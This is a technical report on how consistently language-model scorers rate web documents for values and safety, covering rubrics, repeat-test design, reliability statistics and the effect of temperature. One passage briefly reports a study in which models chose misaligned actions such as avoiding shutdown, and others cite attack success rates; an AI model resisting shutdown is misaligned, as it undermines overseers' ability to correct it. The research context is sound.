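# Run-to-run consistency of language-model scorers rating documents for values

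## What a value score is, and what it means for it to repeat

A value score is a language model's numerical rating of the values or ethics a document expresses, on a stated scale such as 0 to 5. Developers attach these scores to the web pages in a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a new language model learns to predict what comes next. They can then drop the pages with bad scores, repeat the pages with good ones, or rewrite the ones in between. These uses assume that scoring the same page again would give about the same number.

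Developers intervene this early because later training may not undo what a model learned at the start. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are hard to remove after pretraining. They used safety scores to help filter, rewrite and tag a corpus, and the share of attacks that drew harmful output from their models fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The scores were one of several parts of the method, so the drop does not show the effect of scoring alone.

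*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that the corpus matters, which is the premise behind value scoring. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave them choices between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the training text, cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while filtering out discussion of AI cut it only to 31%. The study didn't test a value score, because it filtered with a keyword blocklist rather than a language-model scorer. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team thought it too blunt for production use and left language-model classifiers to future work.

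### From web page to number

Maini and colleagues took pages from FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web text, and gave each one to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a rubric describing what each score means. A page scores 0 if it is fit for any audience, including children; 1 for mild profanity; 2 for mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer; 3 for stereotypes without aggressive intent; 4 for extremist beliefs or encouragement of self-harm; and 5 for hate speech or instructions for illegal acts. The researchers instructed the model to assign the highest level that applies, not to add up points. One sentence can therefore determine the score of a long page, and two readings that differ over that sentence can produce scores several levels apart.

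The model returns a short structured record with a score and a reason, and a program reads the score from it. This step fails when the reply breaks the required format, as about a quarter of replies did when Maini and colleagues tried smaller Llama models as scorers. The team then wrote the start of each reply for the model in the right format, but this meant the model could no longer reason before starting its answer.

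Calling a large model on every page of a corpus is slow and expensive, so developers usually score a sample and train something cheaper on the results. Maini and colleagues trained a small classifier on GPT-4o-mini's scores, ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original rubric alongside it, and kept the higher, less safe score of the two. Pages at 4 or 5 went on to become raw material for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Other pipelines apply a cutoff, the score at or above which the developer keeps a document. (On a scale where high means unsafe, the developer has to turn the scale round first.)

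The second example has a much less detailed rubric. In *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) scored 11.5 million medical texts with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. One of their three scores covers "safety and ethical standards". The model rates how well the content upholds these standards from 1 (low adherence) to 5 (high adherence), but the prompt doesn't describe 2, 3 or 4. They ran the model at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in its choice of words, and about 20% of the replies yielded no readable number. They then switched to averaging the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit. When they fine-tuned a smaller medical model on the dataset, they removed every document with a safety score below 4.

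At the other extreme, *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric of about 8,000 words for 18 properties of a document. Content safety has five named levels (safe, mild concerns, not safe for work, harmful, illegal), and a separate yes-or-no property records whether a document contains personal information about private individuals. Large models labelled the training documents using the full rubric. The team then trained models of at most 4 billion parameters to reproduce the labels from a much shorter prompt, and has released over three billion annotations made this way. A fuller description of each level probably makes the scores more consistent, but this is a guess until someone scores the same pages repeatedly with a long rubric and a short one.

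| Pipeline | What the score covers | Scale | Safe end | Comparison for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Unsafe content in general web pages | 0 to 5 | 0 | GPT-4o-mini's scores on held-out pages |
| Felipe and colleagues | Medical safety and ethical standards | 1 to 5 | 5 | Three clinicians and GPT-4o, on 60 documents |
| Idahl and colleagues | Inappropriate, harmful or illegal content | Five named levels | "safe" | Gemini-3-Pro, on 3,000 documents |

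None of these scales covers values in the full sense. Maini and colleagues' rubric would give a 0 to both a page praising generosity and a page of bolt sizes, since neither contains anything unsafe. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, using models to label texts for moral foundations such as care and fairness, or for values such as tradition and achievement. But its texts are tweets, arguments and survey items, with average lengths of about 8 to 109 words across datasets, and many web pages are far longer.

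MoVa also shows why "scorer" has to mean the language model together with its prompt, rubric and settings, and why reporting only the model's name leaves out much of the measuring instrument. On Reddit comments, Chen and colleagues asked about all the moral foundations in one request, whereas earlier work had used a separate request for each. This raised the F1 score for the authority foundation from 0.21 to 0.43. F1 measures agreement with human labels on a scale from 0 to 1.

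### Four parts of one score

The observed score of a document is the sum of four parts: the document's long-run average under this scorer, a uniform shift, a document-specific shift and repeat error. In symbols, for document *d*, condition *c* and repeat *r*:

$$x_{dcr} = m_d + u_c + s_{dc} + e_{dcr}$$

A condition is anything about the scoring that could have been set differently, such as the temperature, the length of text the model reads, the order of the prompt or the model version. A repeat is another scoring with nothing deliberately changed. The developer picks one set of conditions as the reference, and both shifts are zero under those conditions by definition.

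A forum post about dieting, scored four times under the reference conditions, might get 3, 3, 4 and 3. The average, 3.25, is the best available estimate of *m*, the average score if the queries were repeated indefinitely. The repeat errors are then −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 and −0.25. The sum of their squares divided by three (one less than the number of scores) gives a repeat variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of half a point. With only four scores, the estimate is rough, and the average over a longer run might well be 3.1 or 3.5.

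Now the developer changes a condition, say by showing the model only the first 500 words, and the post gets 4, 4, 4, 3. Its average has risen by half a point to 3.75. If every other document has also gained half a point, the change is a uniform shift, *u* = 0.5, and the order of the documents stays the same. If the other documents' scores have not changed on average, it is a document-specific shift, *s* = 0.5, perhaps because the post's sensible warnings came at the end and were cut off. The developer cannot distinguish these cases from the post's eight scores alone. Nor can the developer rule out that the new condition had no effect, because with this much repeat error the difference between two averages of four scores has a standard error of about 0.35.

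Repeating the query under one set of conditions does not reveal how scores shift when those conditions change. A hundred repeats would estimate the average closely, but only for that model version, prompt and text length.

A uniform shift in scores and a change in their order need different repairs. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), on the grading of short student answers, treats repeated generation as one source of variation and separately notes that different models may rank answers alike but differ in severity. A pure difference in severity shifts every score by the same amount, so a developer who swaps a lenient model for a severe one can move the cutoff by that amount and keep the same pages. Moving the cutoff cannot correct a change in order.

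On a scale with ends, though, the idea of a uniform shift is somewhat idealised. In TheBlueScrubs, about 62% of the texts scored 5.0, the maximum, for safety and ethical standards. A more lenient model version could raise only the other texts' scores, so a general change in leniency would appear as a change in the scores of only some documents.

### Repeating and being right

A score is repeatable if the same document gets the same score again, and correct if it reflects what the document expresses. A scorer that gives every document a 3 has a repeat variance of zero but measures nothing. The term *m* in the model is only the number this particular scorer settles on, so it may not be correct.

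Some of the errors that Maini and colleagues print look like they could repeat from run to run. One web page described a student's motorised sunglasses and opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. Llama 3.1 8B gave it a 4, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure". A smaller Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for illegal activity. The Llama models often assigned 4 or 5 where both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers assigned 0. If a model makes the same error with the joke on every query, the sunglasses page will score 4 each time, and averaging the scores will not correct the error.

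Noise from run to run limits how correct a score can be. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on psychological measurement with language models, defines test–retest reliability as the stability of responses when the same prompt is given to the same model version, with the same settings, on another occasion. If that reliability is 0.40, the score's correlation with a perfectly measured criterion can be at most the square root of 0.40, or about 0.63. At 0.90, near the top of what psychologists expect of established human tests, the maximum is about 0.95. The actual correlation can be anywhere between zero and the maximum.

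Comparing a scorer with another rater, as in the table above, mixes the two problems. Idahl and colleagues report an overall agreement of 0.779 between their 4-billion-parameter model and Gemini-3-Pro across 17 properties. Part of the shortfall from 1 will come from steady differences in judgement. Another part may come from disagreements that would fall on different documents in a second run, including some due to Gemini's own labels, but we can't measure how much from one pass over the documents.

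A score can also be consistent and accurate about the text but of little use for filtering. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training on example conversations, where harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's safety. They removed the 20% of examples whose effect on the model most resembled the effect of unsafe answers. This lowered the success rate of one type of attack by up to 22% and worked better than removal guided by a language-model judge, a gap that running the judge twice would not have closed.

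### What researchers have and have not measured

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that scores web documents for values twice with the same scorer and reports how much the scores changed, though one may exist under another name. Felipe and colleagues report no repeat test. Their full pipeline took 27 days on eight high-end processors, which is a fair reason not to score all 11.5 million documents twice, but rescoring 500 of them would have been practical.

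Some published consistency figures do not supply the missing evidence. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) reports test–retest intraclass correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 for scores of 43 research papers, where 1 means perfect repetition. The model scored each paper only once, and a simulation then added noise of an assumed size 2,000 times, so the correlations follow from that assumption. According to the paper, live repeated runs are needed before anyone relies on these values.

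Research on how language models answer personality and values questionnaires includes real repeats. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the valid pairs. For 35 other items that recurred across questionnaires with the same response scale, each model's average answer was much steadier, with a correlation of 0.915 between the two administrations. This suggests that single answers vary more than averages do. However, describing itself is a different task for a model than judging a page, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this literature, reports that the reliability findings are mixed and depend on the construct, the test format, the prompting and the model.

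The evidence on value scores must therefore come from neighbouring tasks. Essay grading has long texts and graded rubrics, but the essays in a batch usually answer one question, while web pages share no question or topic. In answer grading, there is often a reference answer, which a value rubric cannot include. Safety classification covers the same subject matter but often uses two categories instead of six levels. Political text annotation involves similarly contested judgements, but mostly on short passages. In all these tasks, the random choice of words can change a score, so the methods for measuring repeat error transfer well to value scores. Estimates of the error's size are less transferable because they depend on how many documents lie near a boundary between two levels. Maini and colleagues note that most pages in a pretraining corpus score 0. On such a corpus, a scorer could repeat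 its score on 95% of pages and still change its score on nearly all the pages the filter is meant to catch.

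## Designing a repeat test and choosing the statistic

In a repeat test, a developer has the model score each document in a sample several times and compares the scores. The calls cost little and the arithmetic is short. Most mistakes come from choosing the wrong documents or reading too much into the wrong statistic.

### Running the test

The developer first draws documents at random from the corpus, perhaps 500 of them, so that the results represent the corpus as a whole. If 95% of pages score 0, only about 25 of the 500 will score anything else, which is too few to learn much about the pages a filter acts on. The developer therefore scores a larger sample once and picks a second group of perhaps 200 documents that score within one level of the filter's cutoff. That first score shouldn't count as one of the repeats. Some pages will have scored near the cutoff by chance, and their next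 scores will tend to be further from it, so including the first score would make the scorer look noisier than it is. The developer should also report results for the two groups separately, because pooling them would over-represent pages near the cutoff.

Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, advises researchers to keep to one version of a model, to document the version, prompt and parameters, and never to annotate through a chat website, where they can't control the version or settings. For a value scorer, the developer should also log the rubric, the number of words the model receives from each page, the limit on reply length, the time of every call and the code that reads the score. The developer should save the text of the pages too, since a live page may change between repeats.

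The random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, should vary between runs. If it is fixed, a scorer may produce the same reply every time, and the test would find no variation even though that reply is one of many possible ones. A cache that returns stored replies can hide variation in the same way, so the developer has to turn it off. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) asked three models to pick the best of five answers to reasoning questions, 100 times per question, and changed only the seed. Agreement among the three models was 0.167 in one replication and 1.00 in another, with a median of 0.433. A researcher who ran the comparison only once could have reported any of these values.

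Each repeat needs its own call. If the model writes five scores in one reply, it can read the first while writing the second, and the five will probably agree more than five separate readings would. Repeats should also fall on different days. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, point out that outputs can vary even under identical settings, because of parallel processing, low-precision arithmetic and, in some models, the random routing of text to different sub-networks. Five calls in the same minute may share these conditions. Clinical researchers face a similar problem when they retest patients. *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults* tested people on separate days and gave the day its own variance term. A developer who scores every document once a day for five days can also include a variance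 term for the day.

Scoring 700 documents five times each takes 3,500 calls. If each call uses 2,000 input tokens (word fragments), the input costs about a dollar in total at the price Barrie and colleagues list for GPT-4o-mini, 15 cents per million tokens. Five repeats is a compromise, because two are enough to estimate the typical noise over hundreds of documents, but a good estimate for a single document takes many more than five.

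The developer also keeps every raw reply, including those the program can't read. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, grade 210 short answers against ten-item checklists, and obtained a full set of readable verdicts for 180 of them. The other 30 came from three of the 15 questions and included every answer to two of them. The model got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong on those 180 answers; counting every unreadable verdict as an error would raise the figure to 18.3%. The released data don't include the raw replies, so nobody can tell whether the cause was truncation, formatting or refusal.

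When a model scores documents for values, unreadable replies could well cluster on the worst pages, because the model may refuse to discuss them. A developer who discards these replies would then be testing the scorer on the easier part of the corpus. It is better to count the unreadable replies, note which pages produce them only on some days, and treat them in the keep-or-drop results exactly as the real pipeline would.

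### Six statistics on the same scores

Two invented batches of nine documents illustrate the statistics. The scorer rates each document four times on a scale from 0 to 5, where higher is better. Each document gets the same score three times and a score one point higher or lower once, like the dieting post in the previous section, which scored 3, 3, 4 and 3. In the varied batch, the documents' averages are 0.75, 1.25, 1.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 3.25, 3.25 and 3.75. In the similar batch, five documents average 2.25 and the others average 1.25, 1.75, 2.75 and 3.25.

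Exact agreement is the chance that two repeats of the same document give the same score. If document *d* receives the score *v* on $n_{dv}$ of its *k* repeats, then over *n* documents

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\frac{\sum_v n_{dv}(n_{dv}-1)}{k(k-1)}$$

For the dieting post this is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3), or 50%. Every document has the same pattern, so both batches also come to 50%. Exact agreement is easy to explain, but it treats a change from 3 to 4 the same as a change from 0 to 5. Some people instead report the share of documents on which all repeats agree, which drops as the number of repeats grows, so anyone reporting agreement has to state which of the two measures they used.

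The within-document standard deviation is the square root of a document's repeat variance:

$$s_d = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_r (x_{dr}-\bar{x}_d)^2}{k-1}}$$

$s_d$ is half a point for every document here, as it was for the dieting post, but it will vary among real documents. Reading the twenty with the highest $s_d$ is probably the quickest way to find an ambiguous line in the rubric.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) condenses these into one typical error for a single score:

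$$\mathrm{SEM} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d s_d^2}$$

The developer averages the variances and then takes the square root, which gives 0.5 points in both batches. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, gives the equivalent formula $\mathrm{SEM} = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\mathrm{ICC}}$, where $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. If the daily averages also vary, the developer should add the variance between days before taking the square root, because a page scored only once is subject to both kinds of error.

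The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the noise with the differences between documents. If $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the documents' long-run averages and $\sigma_e^2$ the repeat variance,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive the estimate from two mean squares. $MS_B$ is *k* times the variance of the document averages, and $MS_W$ is the average repeat variance:

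$$\mathrm{ICC} \approx \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

In the varied batch, the document averages have a variance of 1.0625, so $MS_B$ is 4.25 and the ICC is (4.25 − 0.25) / (4.25 + 0.75) = 0.80. In the similar batch, the variance is 0.3125, so $MS_B$ is 1.25 and the ICC is 1.00 / 2.00 = 0.50. The scorer is equally noisy in both batches, with a repeat variance of 0.25. The ICC is lower in the similar batch only because the between-document variance is 0.25 there, compared with 1.0 in the varied batch.

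The formula above assumes that no repeat is systematically higher than another. When a test runs over several days, Liljequist and colleagues recommend also computing the absolute-agreement ICC, which counts a general rise from one day to the next as error, and the consistency ICC, which ignores it. Suppose the developer scores the varied batch once on Monday and once on Tuesday, and Tuesday's scores are all half a point higher, apart from the usual noise. The consistency ICC stays at 0.80, but the absolute-agreement ICC falls to about 0.73 because its denominator now includes the variance between the two days, 0.125. If all three versions are nearly equal, there is no sign of a systematic difference and the simple formula is enough. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher, Liljequist and colleagues call the simple version invalid and advise reporting the other two.

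Statistical software often reports two ICCs, one for a single score and a higher one for the average of all *k* repeats. A developer who will score each page only once needs the single-score ICC. McDonald's omega, the statistic Schroeder and Wood-Doughty chose, also measures the reliability of the combined repeats, so omega over 100 repeats can be close to 1 even when single judgements vary a lot.

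Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within documents with the disagreement to expect if the same scores fell on documents at random:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two scores of the same document, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two scores in the data. Perfect repetition gives an alpha of 1, chance-level repetition gives about 0, and worse-than-chance repetition gives a negative value. The developer chooses the distance. With squared differences, a change from 3 to 4 counts as 1 and a change from 0 to 5 counts as 25, and alpha comes out close to the ICC, at 0.79 and 0.48 in the two batches. With the nominal distance, meant for unordered categories, all changes count equally. Alpha can also handle data with some scores missing, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, but that doesn't help if the missing scores belong to the most difficult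 pages.

Agreement on keep or drop is the chance that two repeat scores of the same document fall on the same side of the cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, a document that scores 2, 2, 2 and 3 changes sides, while one that scores 3, 3, 3 and 4 doesn't. Agreement is 83% in the varied batch, where three documents change sides, and 67% in the similar batch, where six do. Moving the cutoff would change these figures even if the scores stayed the same.

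| Statistic | What it measures | Varied batch | Similar batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Chance of the same score twice | 50% | 50% |
| Within-document standard deviation | Scatter of one document's scores | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard error of measurement | Typical error of one score, in points | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ICC | Share of variance that lies between documents | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | Agreement beyond chance | 0.79 | 0.48 |
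| Keep-or-drop agreement, cutoff 3 | Chance of the same decision twice | 83% | 67% |

### When most pages score the same

A narrow range of documents lowers the ICC even if the scorer is unchanged, an effect statisticians call range restriction. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* mentions the same effect in medical imaging, where researchers get a higher ICC from the same scanner if they recruit participants with larger differences in age. The paper also uses a common grading, in which 0.75 to 0.90 is "good" and 0.50 to 0.75 is "moderate". By that grading, the scorer in the example is good on one batch and moderate on the other.

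Web text is an extreme case. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 pages twice for harmful content, with 0 for harmless, and drops any page that scores 1 or more. On 950 pages both scores are 0, on 10 pages both are 1, and on 40 pages one score is 0 and the other 1. Exact agreement is 96% and the SEM is only 0.14 points, yet the ICC is 0.31. All three figures are correct: nearly every page is an easy 0, and the scorer does a poor job of telling the few others apart from them. (The calculation of an ICC usually assumes roughly bell-shaped data, so its confidence intervals deserve little trust here.)

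The keep-or-drop figure has the same weakness as exact agreement: 96% of decisions match, mostly because both runs keep the same 950 harmless pages. Törnberg gives the parallel warning about accuracy, that a model can reach 90% by putting everything in a category that covers 90% of the texts. Researchers who test yes-or-no questionnaire items, as in *Arabic version of the Extended Nordic Musculoskeletal Questionnaire*, therefore report agreement on the yes answers and on the no answers separately. For a filter, the figure to look at is agreement on drops. If both runs drop *a* pages and exactly one run drops another *b*,

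$$P_{\text{drop}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b}$$

In the example this is 20 / 60, or 33%. If the 40 unstable pages split evenly, each run drops 30 pages and the two runs have only 10 of them in common. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction in one number:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ = 0.96 is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ = 0.942 is the agreement expected if two runs each drop 3% of pages at random. Kappa is then 0.31, like the ICC.

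The SEM can also depend on which documents are in the sample. *Superior reproducibility and repeatability in automated quantitative pupillometry*, a paper on measuring pupils, describes agreement in the units of the scale as independent of the population, which may hold for an instrument whose error is the same at every reading. But a value score can't go below 0, and the scorer rarely varies its score for a page of bolt sizes, so a corpus full of such pages has a small SEM even if scores for the other pages vary widely between runs. Among the 50 pages that scored 1 at least once, the SEM is 0.63 points, though this somewhat overstates the noise because it leaves out unstable pages that happened to score 0 twice. The developer should therefore compute the SEM separately for pages near the cutoff, and report an ICC only for the random sample, alongside the standard deviation between documents.

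### A coefficient that described the answers

The grading experiment by Zhu, the source of the parse failures above, supplies measured evidence on how much the spread of the material matters. Zhu assembled the 210 answers from sentences that either did or didn't state each of the ten claims on the checklist, and therefore knew the right verdict on every item. The statistic was KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient for yes-or-no items:

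$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s_X^2}\right)$$

*K* is the number of checklist items, $p_j$ is the share of answers that get credit for item *j*, and $s_X^2$ is the variance of the total scores. For the 180 readable answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 on the model's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free verdicts. The 0.52 does not measure the model's reliability, since a grader that never makes a mistake would get almost the same value.

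The match was partly luck. With only 13 questions left, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.073 to +0.074. Zhu also checked what would happen if errors occurred at the same rates but independently, and the coefficient dropped to 0.470 on average. The model's real errors clustered within particular answers, which made its verdicts on those answers look more consistent and brought the coefficient back up.

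Zhu then simulated sets of 210 answers while holding the error rate at 4.72%. When all the answers were equally good on average, KR-20 was 0.01. As their quality varied more, it rose to 0.10, 0.32, 0.52 and 0.68. A scorer with a 20% error rate could get a slightly higher coefficient on a more varied set (0.457) than one with a 10% error rate on a narrower set (0.451).

KR-20 measures how far the items of a checklist agree with one another about which answers are better. Zhu scored each answer once, so these KR-20 values don't estimate how often a value score would change between runs. Like the ICC, KR-20 compares the differences between documents with the total variance, so both statistics depend on how varied the documents are. This dependence is also a reason to distrust universal pass marks. Zhu objects to a paper by Choi and colleagues that treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that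 a model can't serve as a judge, because reliability also depends on how varied the samples are.

Zhu proposes computing the same coefficient on error-free verdicts and printing it beside the model's. This doesn't help with a repeat test, because an error-free scorer would repeat itself exactly, so its ICC would be 1 on any set of documents whose scores differ at all. Zhu's other remedy, reporting the spread of the material next to the coefficient, works just as well for value scores.

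Zhu is sceptical of repeat tests in general. In an earlier pilot, 20 answers got identical scores on two occasions, and Zhu notes that the resulting coefficient of 1.000 would have been the same for a good judge or a bad one. Repeating one prompt also doesn't measure the effect of its wording. Both points are right, but a repeat test is still useful because a developer needs to know how much sampling noise is in the scores. The pilot was also too small to rule out such noise. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding no change in 20 answers is compatible with a scorer that changes its score on up to about 14% of answers.

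### Repeated runs as raters

Barrie and colleagues provide the repeat test in a ready-made form, as a procedure called Prompt Stability Scoring with its own Python package. The idea comes from content analysis, where researchers check whether a human coder assigns the same labels when reading the same texts again. Barrie and colleagues put another run of the same prompt in place of the second reading. Each run counts as one rater, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the raters agree. (The procedure has a second half, which rewords the prompt.)

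One study ran each prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts and computed alpha in two ways. The cumulative score uses all the runs so far. It gives the overall level of agreement and shows when further runs stop changing it. The adjacent-run score compares each run only with the one before, and can reveal a sudden change that the cumulative score would smooth out. Plotting both for a value scorer that runs on successive days would require no extra runs.

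The team tried this on six collections of political text with two labelling tasks each:

- tweets by US senators, for party and for populism
- UK party manifestos, as left or right and on a 10-point scale
- New York Times articles, for tone, once with all articles and once with short ones only
- tweets about US politics, for their stance on Trump, with and without a "none" option
- British survey answers about the most important issue, with 6 or 12 categories
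- profiles of US voters, to predict a vote for Biden or Trump, with and without political details

With GPT-3.5-turbo, agreement quickly settled at a high level on most tasks. The cumulative score took longer to settle on populism and the short news articles. The voter profiles without party and ideology did worst on both scores, even though the model had only two options, because the profiles contained too little information to decide between them. Pages that barely express any values might be scored inconsistently for the same reason, unless the rubric clearly assigns them to one level.

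The 10-point manifesto scale is the closest task here to a value score, and its results were highly stable. That is encouraging, but the squared distance that the team used for this task gives little weight to a move from 6 to 7, and manifestos probably cover a wide range from left to right. Both of these raise alpha. A scorer with the same error in points would get a lower alpha on a corpus of mostly neutral pages.

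Barrie and colleagues also removed labels in the wrong format. Agreement on the survey answers then improved sharply and became almost constant from run to run, but agreement on the voter profiles hardly improved. Low agreement can thus come from the format of the replies or from the task itself, and rerunning the analysis without the malformed labels is a quick way to find out which. The developer of a filter still has to decide what to do with a page that gets a malformed reply.

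They treat 0.8 as a reference point, not a strict pass mark, which seems right given how much alpha depends on the texts. Their confidence intervals are harder to recommend because the software resamples individual labels, and 30 labels of one text are not 30 independent pieces of evidence about the corpus. Zhu resampled whole questions with all their answers. The equivalent for web text is to resample whole pages with all their repeats, or whole websites if the sample contains many pages from the same sites.

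The texts were also shorter than most web pages, averaging 483 tokens per call for the full set of news articles and under 125 for everything else. The team kept the temperature at 0.1 throughout, so they didn't measure how much agreement a scorer would lose at a higher setting.

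## Repeating the same query, and what temperature does

Most repeat error starts with a random draw. A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running the model draws one token in proportion to those probabilities. When the next token is the score, two calls with the same document can draw different digits from identical probabilities. The temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the most probable token, so lowering it helps keep scores stable. But many hosted models still change some of their scores at a temperature of zero, and a score that has stopped changing may not be close to the document's average score.

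### How the software draws a score

The model gives each candidate token *i* a raw number $z_i$, which engineers call a logit. The software divides the logits by the temperature *T* and converts them to probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the token probabilities are the model's own. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, which shifts probability toward the most probable token. The logits are divided by the temperature, so zero can't be used directly. When the temperature is set to zero, the software instead takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

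An easier way to apply the same formula by hand is to raise each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model is scoring a page about a quarrel between neighbours from 0 to 5, where higher is better, and gives a probability of 0.10 to a score of 2, 0.60 to a 3 and 0.30 to a 4. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, and the squares are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the second row of the table.

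| Temperature | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Average | Standard deviation | Chance that two repeats agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.20 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 3.17 | 0.43 | 65% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 100% |

Another common setting, top-p, also narrows the draw by restricting it to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the quarrel page can no longer score 2, so its average rises to 3.33 and its standard deviation falls to 0.47. A developer who logs the temperature but not top-p has therefore recorded only some of the settings that affect the scores.

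### What a temperature of zero leaves out

At temperature zero, the quarrel page scores 3 on every run. The developer would see no variance in a repeat test and might conclude that the page is an easy case, although the model gave a 40% probability to other scores. A page with a 98% probability of a 3 would produce the same results, so repeating the query at temperature zero can't distinguish the two pages.

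The score of 3 also differs from the page's long-run average, which is 3.2 if a temperature of 1 is the reference condition. Switching to zero therefore moves the page's score by −0.2. A page with the probabilities reversed (0.30 for a 2, 0.60 for a 3 and 0.10 for a 4) averages 2.8, so its score moves by +0.2. The shift depends on the document, and these two pages both score 3 at temperature zero even though their averages differ by 0.4 points.

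A temperature of 0 may still be the better choice for a developer who can make only one call per page. On the quarrel page, the score at 0 differs from the average by 0.2 points every time, whereas a single draw at a temperature of 1 typically differs by 0.6. Averaging nine draws would reduce that typical difference to 0.2.

Temperature zero does much worse when the probability is split between distant scores. This can easily happen under the safety rubric by Maini and colleagues, where the worst passage sets the score. One remark that could be a joke or a threat might give a page a 60% chance of a 0, for harmless, and a 40% chance of a 4. Its average score is 1.6, but at temperature zero it scores 0 on every run, with no sign of a problem in the results. In a web corpus, pages with a small chance of a bad score probably far outnumber pages with a large chance, so lowering the temperature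 would tend to make the corpus look cleaner.

### When the model reasons before it scores

The table describes a scorer whose reply begins with the score. Many prompts ask for an explanation first, and some models reason at length before they answer. The temperature then acts on every word of the reasoning, and the chance of a score *v* is a sum over all the explanations *w* that the model might write:

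$$P(v) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(v \mid w)$$

When the model writes an explanation before its score, much of the randomness moves from the digit to the explanation. Once the model has written that the page mocks a disabled neighbour, a low score may be almost certain. Another run might say that the same page describes a reconciliation, which may make a high score almost certain. The probabilities of the final digit alone would therefore make the scorer look very steady.

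Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most probable score. Suppose the model explains its score before giving it, and has four ways to open the explanation. One has a probability of 40% and always ends in a score of 4, while the other three have 20% each and always end in a 3. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives a 3 on 60% of runs, but greedy decoding gives a 4 every time.

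### Repeats at ordinary temperatures

The experiments below use models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than the strongest models of October 2026. But a developer rating millions of pages is likely to use small, cheap models like these.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) has the most repeats per text. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored pairs of answers to 29 questions. Each model scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, at the default temperature of 1. The ICC for a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. With both models pooled, 44.7% of the variance in scores was between repeats of the same answer, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.60 points.

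Yagubyan classes an ICC below 0.60 as poor to moderate. That result depended heavily on the answers, which all came from capable models and averaged 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. The published variances imply a standard deviation between answers of only about 0.67 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points and the same noise, the ICC would have been about 0.92. But the noise might have changed too, because an answer near 9.4 has little room to score higher, while one in the middle of the scale can move in both directions. So 0.60 may be too low for mediocre texts.

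The 0.60-point figure carries over to a value scorer better than the ICC does. If noise grows in proportion to the width of the scale, it corresponds to about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 5. This conversion is rough because a model probably doesn't use ten levels in the same way as six.

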